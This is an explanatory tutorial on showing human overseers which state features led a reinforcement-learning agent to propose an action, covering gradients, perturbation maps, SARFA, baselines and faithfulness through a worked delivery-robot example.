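# Showing a human overseer which state features led a learning agent to propose an action

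## What it means to show the features behind a proposed action

A feature explanation shows a person which parts of a situation a learning agent's choice of action depended on. A learning agent is a system that observes a state and selects an action, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than handwritten rules. Examples include a traffic-light controller that learned by trial and error and a language model that asks permission before it runs a command. The overseer is the person who approves, refuses or corrects the proposed action. An observer is anyone who reads the explanation, whether or not they can stop the action.

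An overseer who sees only the proposed action "go left" must either approve it on trust or work the problem out from scratch. If the display also marks the door sensor reading that led to the proposal, the overseer can check whether the door is open.

### States, policies and Q-values

A state is what the agent observes at one moment. A state feature is any part of it that a person can name or point to, such as a pixel, an object on a screen, a battery reading or a passage of text. Researchers often distinguish the true state of the world from the observation, which is the partial view that reaches the agent. The features in an explanation always come from the observation.

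A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward. Later rewards normally count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of that total if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, so it combines immediate and distant rewards in one number.

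The simplest way to get from Q-values to an action is the greedy choice: take the action with the highest one. The alternative is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax formula,

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, use this conversion so that a method built for probabilities also fits agents that compute only Q-values. Many other agents need no conversion, because their networks output probabilities directly.

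### A delivery robot

The example used from here on is invented. A delivery robot stands at a junction and can go left, go right or wait. It observes three features: whether the left door is open, whether a person is standing in the right corridor, and whether its battery is full. Q(left) is 2 if the door is open and −1 if it is closed. Q(right) is 1 if a person stands in the corridor and 3 if nobody does. Q(wait) is 0. A full battery adds 3 to all three Q-values. With a low battery the possible states look like this:

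| Left door | Right corridor | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(wait) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | person | 2 | 1 | 0 | left |
| open | empty | 2 | 3 | 0 | right |
| closed | person | −1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| closed | empty | −1 | 3 | 0 | right |

Now the door is open, a person is there and the battery is low, as in the first row. The softmax probabilities are 0.665 for left, 0.245 for right and 0.090 for waiting, and the robot proposes left.

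The probability of 0.665 depends on the scale of the rewards, so it does not measure the chance that left is the right decision. If the designers had doubled every reward, the Q-values would be 4, 2 and 0. The ranking would be the same, but the probability of left would be 0.867.

Before the robot moves, its proposal goes to the overseer, along with whatever display the designers have provided. If the overseer approves, the action runs, the robot observes the new state and the loop starts again. If the overseer refuses, the action does not run; if the overseer corrects it, a substitute runs instead. The overseer may have little time to decide. In Gozlan and Goldman's traffic study, the agent recommends a signal phase every five simulated seconds, and a human operator has to follow or override it.

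### Three questions an overseer may ask

An overseer who sees an agent propose "left" may want to know which inputs the choice depended on and what future the agent's estimates predict. They will surely also want to know whether going left is a good idea. In ordinary speech, "why left?" can cover all three questions, but each needs different evidence.

An attribution gives each state feature a score for how much the agent's output depended on it. If the state is an image, designers usually draw the scores over it as a saliency map, with the high-scoring regions highlighted. Attributions only cover the inputs. For the robot, a correct one would highlight the open door and the person in the corridor, but the overseer would still not know what makes up the 2 in Q(left). It might come from a quick delivery with some risk of a collision, or a slow delivery with none. Reward decomposition shows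 this by splitting a Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward.

An overseer can't be sure from either display whether the action is good. If a cleaner had just mopped the floor behind the left door and the robot had no sensor for wet floors, every Q-value and attribution score would stay the same.

Gozlan and Goldman built an example in a traffic simulator. Their agent controls the signals at a single four-way junction and observes 21 numbers, including the active phase and the queues near the stop line. Ten minutes into a run, they placed a stationary vehicle on the northbound lane, upstream of the sensors, and left it there for ten minutes. A queue grew where the agent could not observe it, so the lane still registered as having light traffic. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, identified the features that drove the agent's choice. The choice looked reasonable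 given those features, but the attribution did not show its consequences.

Their own tool simulates and compares the consequences of the agent's preferred action and its second choice. Shortly after the blockage began, it recommended that the operator intervene. This is a fair but limited demonstration that the question about consequences needs its own evidence. They designed the scenario to expose the weakness of attribution, they have yet to test the tool with operators, and the lookahead covers only three decisions, or fifteen simulated seconds. The tool also relies on a simulation of the junction, which in real use would presumably include the stalled car only if someone had reported it.

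Other designers show several kinds of evidence side by side. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines saliency maps with reward decomposition and an analysis of the flight path. Its maps score inputs such as the aircraft's position, the coordinates of a no-fly zone and the target's location. The target dominates these scores in the last stretch of the flight, and the paper concludes that the agent's focus has shifted entirely to reaching its goal. But input scores alone cannot establish what the agent is trying to achieve.

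There is some evidence, though from small numbers of people, that people learn different things from the two displays. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants described how they thought a game-playing agent worked. Thirteen noted that it was driven by maximising its score, and nine of them had seen bars showing the decomposed rewards. Fifteen mentioned that it changed its behaviour when it was about to lose, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

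### One action or the whole policy

An explanation of one action covers a single state, while an explanation of the policy covers every state. The first kind would cover why the robot proposes left now, with this door open and this person in the way. The table above is short enough that the whole policy fits in a sentence: the robot goes left when the door is open and someone is standing in the right corridor, and otherwise it goes right. The battery doesn't affect the choice, since it raises all three Q-values equally. An overseer judging one proposal needs the first kind of explanation, but a building manager deciding whether to allow the robot in at all would do better with the second.

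Real policies are too complex to describe in a sentence, and researchers have published more papers on explaining them than on explaining single actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and counted 192 papers that explain a policy and 105 that explain an action. Another 11 explain a trajectory (one run of states and actions), 17 explain the learning process, and 3 explain the agent's objective.

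They also give a case in which explaining single actions fails however good the method is. A music recommender works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. Any one of those choices might be fine. The fault is in the frequency, so an overseer who reviews recommendations one at a time, each with its highlighted features, finds nothing to object to.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

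Suppose the robot's display read "Left, because the battery is low and the left route is shorter." This explanation would be false, though plausible, because a change in the battery adds or subtracts the same 3 for every option and so cannot affect the choice.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations, and a display of features can meet one without the other. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome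 in this case, because the judge acts on it.

They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness. If people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on. A display can therefore help an overseer while misinforming them about the agent. A faithful display may also be too cluttered for anyone to use.

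Whether an explanation is faithful is also distinct from whether the agent is right. An overseer should want a faithful explanation of a bad action, because it exposes the bad reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that explain themselves, and cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

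Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Their reason is that an explanation is an approximation, which loses information by definition, so it will be wrong for some inputs. This seems the right standard for oversight, but it is hard to apply to a large network. As *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out, nobody can confirm that a heat map shows a deep network's true reason for a decision when the true reason is unknown. The robot's explanation is easy to check only because its Q-values are written out above.

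### From gradient maps to a survey of the field

The first saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning agents were made for agents that played Atari games. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) used a technique from image classification to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. Their network estimated separately how good a state was and how much better one action was than another. In the driving game Enduro, the map for the state's value highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The map for the actions was nearly blank on an empty road and lit up when a car was directly ahead. They made the maps to illustrate their new architecture, not to inform an overseer.

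*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes a tool that uses gradient saliency maps to study whole policies. The tool arranged 120,000 game states on a two-dimensional chart, placing states close together if the network represented them similarly. Clicking any point displayed the game image and its saliency map.

Gradient maps were hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) explained that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, such as a pattern of pixels that no game would ever show. They used perturbation instead, blurring one small region at a time and measuring how much the output changed. They drew one map for the policy and another for the estimated value of the state. In Pong, as the agent prepared its winning shot, the policy map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing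 else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence that worked against one predictable opponent, which they could not have told from watching it play. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) mapped objects rather than pixels. Their map of Ms. Pac-Man shaded whole ghosts and pellets, because they thought people could make little sense of a vague cloud of pixels.

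*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them cited saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. Its experiments showed that such interpretations of the maps often fail when tested.

The broadest recent account is Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026. It covers more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and sorts them by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how. Explanations of a single action divide into feature importance, which concerns the inputs, and expected outcomes, which concern what the action would lead to. The 54 feature-importance works break down as follows:

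| Type of work | Count | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 32 | a heat map over an image of the state |
| Model-agnostic approaches | 15 | a score for each feature |
| Counterfactual states | 5 | a similar state in which the agent would act differently |
| Others | 2 | for example, the most relevant feature with a sentence about it |

Of the 32 saliency-map works, 15 use attention mechanisms (parts of the network that weight regions of the image), 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. Model-agnostic methods treat the agent as a black box. The survey lists 13 model-agnostic works that use SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, a way of sharing credit among features, and 3 that use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the agent's behaviour around one state. These add up to one more than the survey's stated total, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

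Saulières found 54 works on feature importance, which covers what an agent's choice depended on, and 31 on expected outcomes, which covers what the agent predicts will follow. Most of the work on saliency maps uses Atari games. Only 55 of the 238 papers in the survey that fall squarely within the field compare their explanations with those of another method. Someone choosing a display for a real delivery robot would find many candidates but little evidence for preferring one over another.

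## Choosing the features to show and the question to answer

Displays are hard to compare partly because they answer different questions. Before computing any scores, a designer has to decide what counts as one feature, which of the agent's outputs to explain, which alternative to compare the proposed action with, and what to replace a feature with when testing the effect of removing it. The designer also has to find out whether the agent chose the action for its value. Each decision can change which features the overseer sees.

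### Pixels, objects, variables and concepts

If an agent observes images, pixels are the easiest unit to use because the network already receives them and nobody has to define them. But the resulting map can be hard to read. In the Ms. Pac-Man example from Iyer and colleagues, the agent chooses to go right, and only the object map makes clear which objects mattered. An object in this map scores positive if removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen action, and negative if removing it raises the Q-value. A reader can therefore tell whether an object was a potential gain or a threat to the agent.

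Someone has to list the objects first, though. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made template images of each game's objects by hand, and their software searched the screen for matches. An object without a template gets no score, however much the agent relies on it. Suppose the delivery robot had a camera and had learned to turn left whenever a certain poster was in view. A map that covered only doors and people would not show the poster's influence, but a pixel map could at least highlight that patch of wall.

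In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) score individual pixels, then add up the scores within each object. They average these totals over 50 images, chosen so that every object is present and none overlap. Averaging over such images is better suited to studying how an agent's habits develop than to helping an overseer judge one cluttered scene.

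Named variables, such as the robot's readings for the door, corridor and battery, are the easiest for an overseer to check against the world. When the raw readings mean little to people, designers can translate them into familiar concepts, as *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposes. *LICORICE* (2024) builds the concepts into the agent. One part of the network turns the state into concepts that people have named, and another chooses the action from those concepts. People have to label examples of each concept, and the method is mainly meant to reduce the number of labels needed.

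A designer can instead use concepts that the agent has learned itself. *Prism* (2026) does this with an agent that plays Go. One concept, C16, was active in 15.4% of board states. Replacing the agent's moves in those states with random legal ones cut its win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. C16 marks states where the agent's choice matters, but the explanation "because of C16" would be useless to an overseer until someone worked out what C16 meant on the board.

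People may have no word for a feature that the agent uses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and that researchers will need to coin new words for the machines' concepts. The evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's internal values. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters.

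People can learn some of these concepts, but few overseers will get lessons. They are more likely to see the nearest ordinary word and miss whatever it leaves out. If the robot had an internal feature for "a person about to step towards the left door" and the display labelled it "person", the overseer would not understand why the robot reacted to one person and ignored another.

### Which output to explain

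Attribution scores always explain a particular number. For the robot, this could be Q(left), the probability of left, or the value of the state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent expects from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Because the robot is greedy, this equals the highest Q-value in that state. The table below starts from the same situation as before (door open, person in the corridor, battery low) and changes one feature at a time.

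| Change | Probability of left | Q(left) | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.665 | 2 | 2 |
| close the door | 0.090 | −1 | 1 |
| empty the corridor | 0.259 | 2 | 3 |
| fill the battery | 0.665 | 5 | 5 |

A display that explains the probability would highlight the door and the person. One that explains Q(left) would highlight the door and the battery but leave out the person. One that explains the value of the state would give most weight to the battery. All three would be faithful, but only the first would show the overseer why the agent proposed left rather than another action.

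Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same problem in chess. In their example, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of the position and of every move, so saliency maps based on those values highlight the queen. Their method, SARFA, starts from the softmax probability of the chosen move, which stays the same when every move's value shifts by the same amount.

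The battery's effect cancels out only after the softmax. Greydanus and colleagues compared the network's outputs from just before the softmax because this gave sharper maps. If the robot's designers did the same with its Q-values, the map would highlight the battery, even though the battery has no effect on the probabilities.

Showing which features affect the agent's estimate of the state's value is still useful for other purposes. In the game Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and paddle, while its value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks to score quickly. Someone who wanted to know where the agent expected to earn reward would learn more from the value map.

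None of these outputs is the actual result of the action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the direction on the sign determines which way the car turns, but the routes to the left and right are equally long, so it doesn't affect the length of the trip. The distance on the sign would help predict that length but has no effect on the turn.

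### Left rather than what?

An overseer who asks "why left?" often has another action in mind. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) calls the chosen action the fact and the alternative the foil, and one fact can have many foils. The robot's Q(left) is 1 higher than Q(right). Closing the door or emptying the corridor would reverse that order, so the open door and the person in the corridor both help to explain why the robot prefers left to right. Q(left) is also 2 higher than Q(wait), but emptying the corridor would not change this gap, so the person does not help to explain why the robot prefers going left to waiting.

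Someone has to choose the foil, which is the action to compare with the agent's proposal. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), a "why" question compares the agent's action with its second-best option, and a "why not" question compares it with an action that the user names. The second-best option is a sensible default when there are too many alternatives to list, as with the possible angles of a steering wheel. But it may not be the alternative that the overseer faces. The robot's second-best option is to move right, but if the overseer refuses the move left, the robot stays where it is, so the overseer is choosing between moving left and waiting.

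The foil also affects which features are irrelevant. In Puri and colleagues' chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the move Stockfish played. They designed SARFA to give such features less weight, which makes sense if the question is why Stockfish played its move at all. But a player who asks why Stockfish did not play the other bishop move needs to see that pawn.

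### What it means for a feature to be absent

Suppose the overseer wants to know how much Q(left) depends on the battery reading. The network needs a number for every input, so the designers have to replace the reading with a baseline value, and the battery's score depends on which baseline they choose. Say the battery is low and Q(left) is 2. If the designers code a low battery as 0 and use 0 as the baseline, nothing changes and the battery scores 0. If they use a full battery, Q(left) rises to 5, so the low battery scores −3. If they average over the battery readings from past states, and the battery was full in 80% of those states and low in the rest, Q(left) averages 4.4 and the low battery scores −2.4.

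*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cautions that a neutral baseline may not exist. Zero is a common default, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that it confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a brain-imaging comparison in which a zero baseline gave poor, unreliable results and averages did better.

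For images, the simplest replacement is a grey square, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square adds information. For example, it might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They used blur instead, which they interpret as making the agent less certain where something is. Blurring the ball in Pong therefore tests how much the agent depends on the ball's exact position, rather than whether it needs a ball at all. They blurred only the current frame, and their agents had memory, so a ball may get a low score because the agent could already track it from earlier frames.

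Blur can mislead an agent too. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), some agents controlling robot arms mistook the blurred patch for their target. The researchers instead averaged frames from many runs and replaced each patch with the matching patch from the average image, which gave maps with fewer stray marks. Averaging works less well for a yes-or-no feature because it can produce a value the delivery robot never observes, such as 0.5 for whether a door is open.

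Iyer and colleagues painted over each object with the background colour, which is a natural way to remove a ghost from a maze. Deleting a chess piece changes which moves are legal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after the deletion. If the deleted piece is the one that moved, the move is no longer possible and can't be explained this way.

Beechey and colleagues reject placeholder values for agents that never trained with them, because such an agent has not learned to treat a placeholder as "missing". They average the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits under its own policy, keeping only states that match the features left in place. To show how much this choice affects the explanation, they imagine two cars that both turn right when the whole sign is visible. With the direction hidden, one turns at random and the other still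 turns right because of the distance. The explanation credits only the direction for the first car's turn, but credits direction and distance equally for the second's.

Matching the remaining features has a drawback for an overseer. If the robot's battery were usually low in the evening, when the left door is usually closed, the battery reading would help to predict the door and would receive some of the door's credit. Drawing each replacement independently avoids this, but it can produce unnatural combinations that the agent has never encountered.

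### Actions taken at random

A learning agent sometimes picks an action at random to find out what happens. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, it does this with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With ε at 0.1, the robot would propose waiting about 3% of the time, even though Q(wait) is its lowest Q-value. An attribution method would still produce scores for Q(wait). Only the battery affects that value, so the overseer would read that the robot proposes to wait because its battery is low. That explanation is plausible but false, because the robot chose at random and no feature led to the proposal.

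SARFA does not cover random exploratory actions, since Puri and colleagues assume that the agent always plays the action with the highest expected reward. The overseer can't identify a random choice from the action alone, because a random choice will sometimes be "left". The agent's software has to record how it chose each action, and the display has to mark exploratory actions and withhold the scores for them. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023) notes that exploring robots may choose actions with undesirable outcomes, so the overseer has good reason to want these actions marked.

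An agent can keep taking random actions after training. *Prism* compared its agent with a standard one that probably did worse in tests because it was still taking ε-greedy random actions. Other agents draw every action from their softmax probabilities. If the robot did this, it would wait 9% of the time in the current state. Its features would explain why the probability is 9%, but whether it waited on a given occasion would be a matter of chance.

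### When an explanation expires

Attribution scores describe one version of the policy and can change as the agent trains. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) examined an agent that controls industrial air compressors. After five training iterations, the agent's most influential input was one of the compressor levels, but once it was fully trained, the pressure and the first forecast value mattered most.

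Later updates may change explanations less. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports that, for some attribution methods, scores often shift little from one checkpoint to the next late in fine-tuning. Even then, old explanations may be worse than new ones. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) retrained a fraud detector on newer transactions and tested explanations by replacing the five top-ranked features with typical values. The old model's explanations still identified features that mattered to the new model, but they were consistently less faithful than fresh ones. A fraud detector doesn't act over time as an agent does, so the gap may differ in size for an agent, but the same reason for recomputing explanations applies.

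A display should therefore show the policy's version number and discard its scores when the policy changes. It could also show what the update changed. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares the old and new models' scores for the same input to find which features the new model relies on more or less than the old one did.

### A specification for the robot

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Unit | the three named readings: left door, right corridor, battery |
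| Output | the Q-values |
| Contrast | Q(left) minus Q(right), with an option to switch to Q(left) minus Q(wait) |
| Baseline | the average over values the robot has met, replacing one reading at a time and leaving the others as they are |
| Validity | scores for greedy actions only, computed from the current policy; a warning in place of scores for random actions |

If the robot has encountered every combination of readings equally often, the open door scores 1.5, the person in the corridor scores 1 and the battery scores 0. If the overseer instead compares the proposed action with waiting, the door still scores 1.5, but the person's score drops to 0.

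## Scoring features by changing them and watching the agent

A designer can test whether an agent's choice depends on a feature by changing the feature, running the agent again and comparing the two outputs. Most methods for scoring features are variations on this idea, differing in how they change the feature and which output they compare. For the delivery robot, these differences are enough to move the battery from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

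### Gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Iyer and colleagues describe it for an agent that plays from images. Near the current image s₀, they approximate the Q-value of action a with a straight-line function,

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b,

where w is the gradient ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀ and holds one number for each pixel. A large number means that a slight change in that pixel would move the Q-value a lot. The software runs the network forwards once to get the Q-value and backwards once to get every number in w, so a large image needs no more runs than a small one.

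Suppose the robot's network also accepted fractions, such as 0.5 for a half-open door, and its Q-values varied linearly between the values given earlier. The gradient of Q(left) would be 3 for the door, 0 for the person and 3 for the battery. The gradient of the probability of left would be 0.67, 0.33 and 0, in the same order. The probability gradients rank the features sensibly, but their sizes don't match the effects of changing each feature fully, because the softmax is curved. Closing the door lowers the probability by 0.58, and emptying the corridor lowers it by 0.41.

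A gradient can also miss a feature completely. If the door sensor measured an angle, and Q(left) stayed at 2 for any opening wider than 60 degrees, the gradient at 90 degrees would be zero, even though closing the door would still reverse the robot's choice. Puri and colleagues object more generally that gradient methods depend on the shape of the function close to a few points. They add that these methods do not apply to agents that are not fully differentiable, such as Stockfish.

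Researchers have tried to make gradient maps more readable. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times and averages the gradients,

S(x) = (1/N) Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ = x + noise,

and F is the output to explain. Beylier and colleagues used 20 noisy copies and explained an inner layer of the network rather than its final output. Averaging reduces noise in the map, but it would not help with the door angle unless some of the noise were large enough to push the reading below 60 degrees.

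Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of grids called feature maps, each responding to a certain pattern. It measures how strongly the chosen action's output depends on each feature map, adds the maps together weighted by those strengths, and keeps only the positive part. Four of the seven gradient-based works in Saulières's survey use it. Designers don't have to alter or retrain the agent. However, the feature maps are usually coarser than the image, so the result marks areas rather than individual pixels.

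### Blurring one region at a time

For each position (i, j), the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues mixes the current frame I with a blurred copy A of the same frame:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a soft spot, close to 1 at (i, j) and fading to 0 further away, so only the area around that position becomes blurred. The agent then processes the altered frame, and the method computes two scores:

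policy score = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of outputs just before the softmax, one per action, and V is the agent's estimate of the state's value. The policy score sums the squared changes in u over all actions. Squaring removes the sign, so a region that counts in favour of the chosen action looks the same on the map as one that counts against it.

Their frames measured 80 by 80 pixels. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result, which takes 256 altered frames instead of the 6,400 needed to score every pixel. One network produces both the policy and the value estimate, so the same runs supply the maps for both.

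They note that the policy score is close to a squared gradient taken only in the direction of the blur, and they hypothesize that this is why their maps are easier to read than ordinary gradient maps.

The maps helped the researchers diagnose weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents appeared to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, which they could verify directly, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. The maps did not prove that the reward was at fault.

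They also tested how much the agents relied on memory by shrinking the network's memory values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. But they caution that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The same caution should apply to the maps. If one frame's map is brighter than another's, the agent may simply be closer to switching actions.

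### Removing a whole object

Iyer and colleagues paint over one object at a time and measure how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a),

where s₀ is now the state without the object. They give the cost as 2k runs of the network for k objects. In fact k + 1 are enough, because the original state only needs one run. For the robot, this means four runs for three readings.

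The sign is an advantage over the blur scores, but it is easy to misread. An object with a positive score may raise the Q-values of all the actions equally, so a positive score does not show that the object made the agent pick the chosen action over the others.

### Separating the chosen action from the rest

SARFA, a method by Puri and colleagues, addresses this problem. In the chess position described earlier, a white knight makes Stockfish's bishop move possible, and removing the knight lowers the value of that move much more than the values of the others. Removing the white queen, which is not involved in the move, lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount, yet object masking and the value score both highlight the queen.

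SARFA first turns the Q-values into softmax probabilities and measures how much the probability of the chosen action â falls when a feature changes and the state goes from s to s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a).

If the change lowers every Q-value by the same amount c, every exponential is divided by exp(c). This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so Δp is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity, and it is why the map does not highlight the queen.

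They also want to discount features that mainly affect the other actions, a property they call relevance. To measure it, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes the softmax again over the rest, which gives probabilities R(s, a) before the change and R(s′, a) after it. It compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

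D = Σ R(s′, a) ln [R(s′, a) / R(s, a)].

D is zero if the other actions keep the same proportions, and it grows as they shift. SARFA converts it into a number between 0 and 1,

K = 1 / (1 + D),

and takes the harmonic mean of K and Δp as the feature's score:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either of its two parts is low. To score high, a feature must have a large effect on the chosen action and a small effect on the balance among the other actions.

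### The robot's scores

In the robot's usual situation (door open, person in the corridor, battery low), emptying the corridor lowers the probability of left from 0.665 to 0.259, so Δp is 0.406. Right's share of the probability for the two remaining actions rises from 73% to 95%, which gives a D of 0.170 and a K of 0.855. The harmonic mean of Δp and K is 0.55.

The table, which uses the highest Q-value as the value of the state, shows this result alongside the other scores. The policy score appears twice because Greydanus and colleagues computed it before the softmax, while Puri and colleagues describe it with probabilities.

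| Change | Drop in Q(left) | Value score | Policy score before softmax | Policy score with probabilities | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close the door | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| empty the corridor | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| fill the battery | −3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |

The drop in Q(left) does not reflect the person's effect on the choice, because the person made going right worse rather than making going left better. An overseer who saw only this score would not learn that the robot was avoiding someone. The value score is highest for the battery, which had no effect on the choice. The policy score is also highest for the battery if it is computed from the Q-values without a softmax. Only the last two columns rank the features by their effect on what the robot did.

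SARFA's scores, like the softmax probabilities, depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designers doubled every reward, the person's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.82. The scores are therefore better for ranking features within one decision than for comparing agents.

The formula also handles evidence against the proposal poorly. When the door is open, the corridor is empty and the battery is low, the robot proposes going right with probability 0.705. Closing the door raises this to 0.936, so Δp is negative, but Puri and colleagues define scores to lie between 0 and 1. An overseer would probably want to know that the open door was a reason to go left, and a display can show this by reporting Δp with its sign.

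Puri and colleagues mention that SARFA also cannot show that an empty square mattered, because it perturbs states by removing information. The robot goes right when nobody is in the corridor, but deleting objects from a picture of the empty corridor would not reveal this; someone would have to add a person.

### Does SARFA discount the wrong features?

SARFA discounts the black pawn in the chess position, although the pawn helps to explain why Stockfish passed over the other bishop move. The person in the robot's corridor likewise helps to explain why the robot passed over another action, but SARFA discounts the person only slightly. Removing the relevance term, by fixing K at 1, would raise the person's score from 0.55 to 0.58.

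The discount can become much larger. Suppose the designers train the robot to treat people as a serious hazard, so that Q(right) is −5 rather than 1 when someone is in the corridor. Everything else stays the same.

| Change | Δp | D | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close the door | 0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| empty the corridor | 0.62 | 4.58 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The door and the person now have almost the same effect on the probability of left, but the person's score is about a third of the door's. The person's score is also half what it was for the original robot, even though the person is now a much stronger reason not to go right. This happens because going right is a very bad option with the person there and the best option without them, and D counts that reversal as a sign of irrelevance.

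The relevance term is sensibly meant to keep the map from being cluttered by every change among the legal moves, of which a chess position can have dozens. But D cannot distinguish a change that only reorders moves the agent would never play from one that raises another move above the chosen move.

Puri and colleagues do have evidence for the relevance term. They collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that were important for that move. SARFA's scores agreed with the majority of the players better than the older methods or Δp alone did. This shows that the maps match what experts consider important, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their question may also have favoured the relevance term, since it was about the correct move rather than why the alternatives were worse.

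The gap between two Q-values seems safer for an overseer choosing between actions. With the more cautious robot, closing the door reduces Q(left) − Q(right) by 3, removing the person from the corridor reduces it by 8, and filling the battery leaves it unchanged. These scores correctly show the person as the main reason for preferring left over right.

### Attention built into the agent

Some designers avoid extra runs by building an attention mechanism into the agent. Image regions with small attention weights contribute less to later steps of the calculation. The display can show these weights as a saliency map with almost no extra computation. In Saulières's survey, most of the agents that use attention for explanation have a single attention block near the start of the network.

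Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) object in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that these methods cannot explain an existing agent, because the attention mechanism has to be trained along with it. Someone supervising a finished robot may not be able to retrain it.

It is also unclear what the attention weights explain. The robot's network needs the battery reading to get its Q-values right, so a large attention weight on the battery would be reasonable even though the battery does not affect the choice. Attention weights show which inputs could have influenced the output, but later steps determine whether they did.

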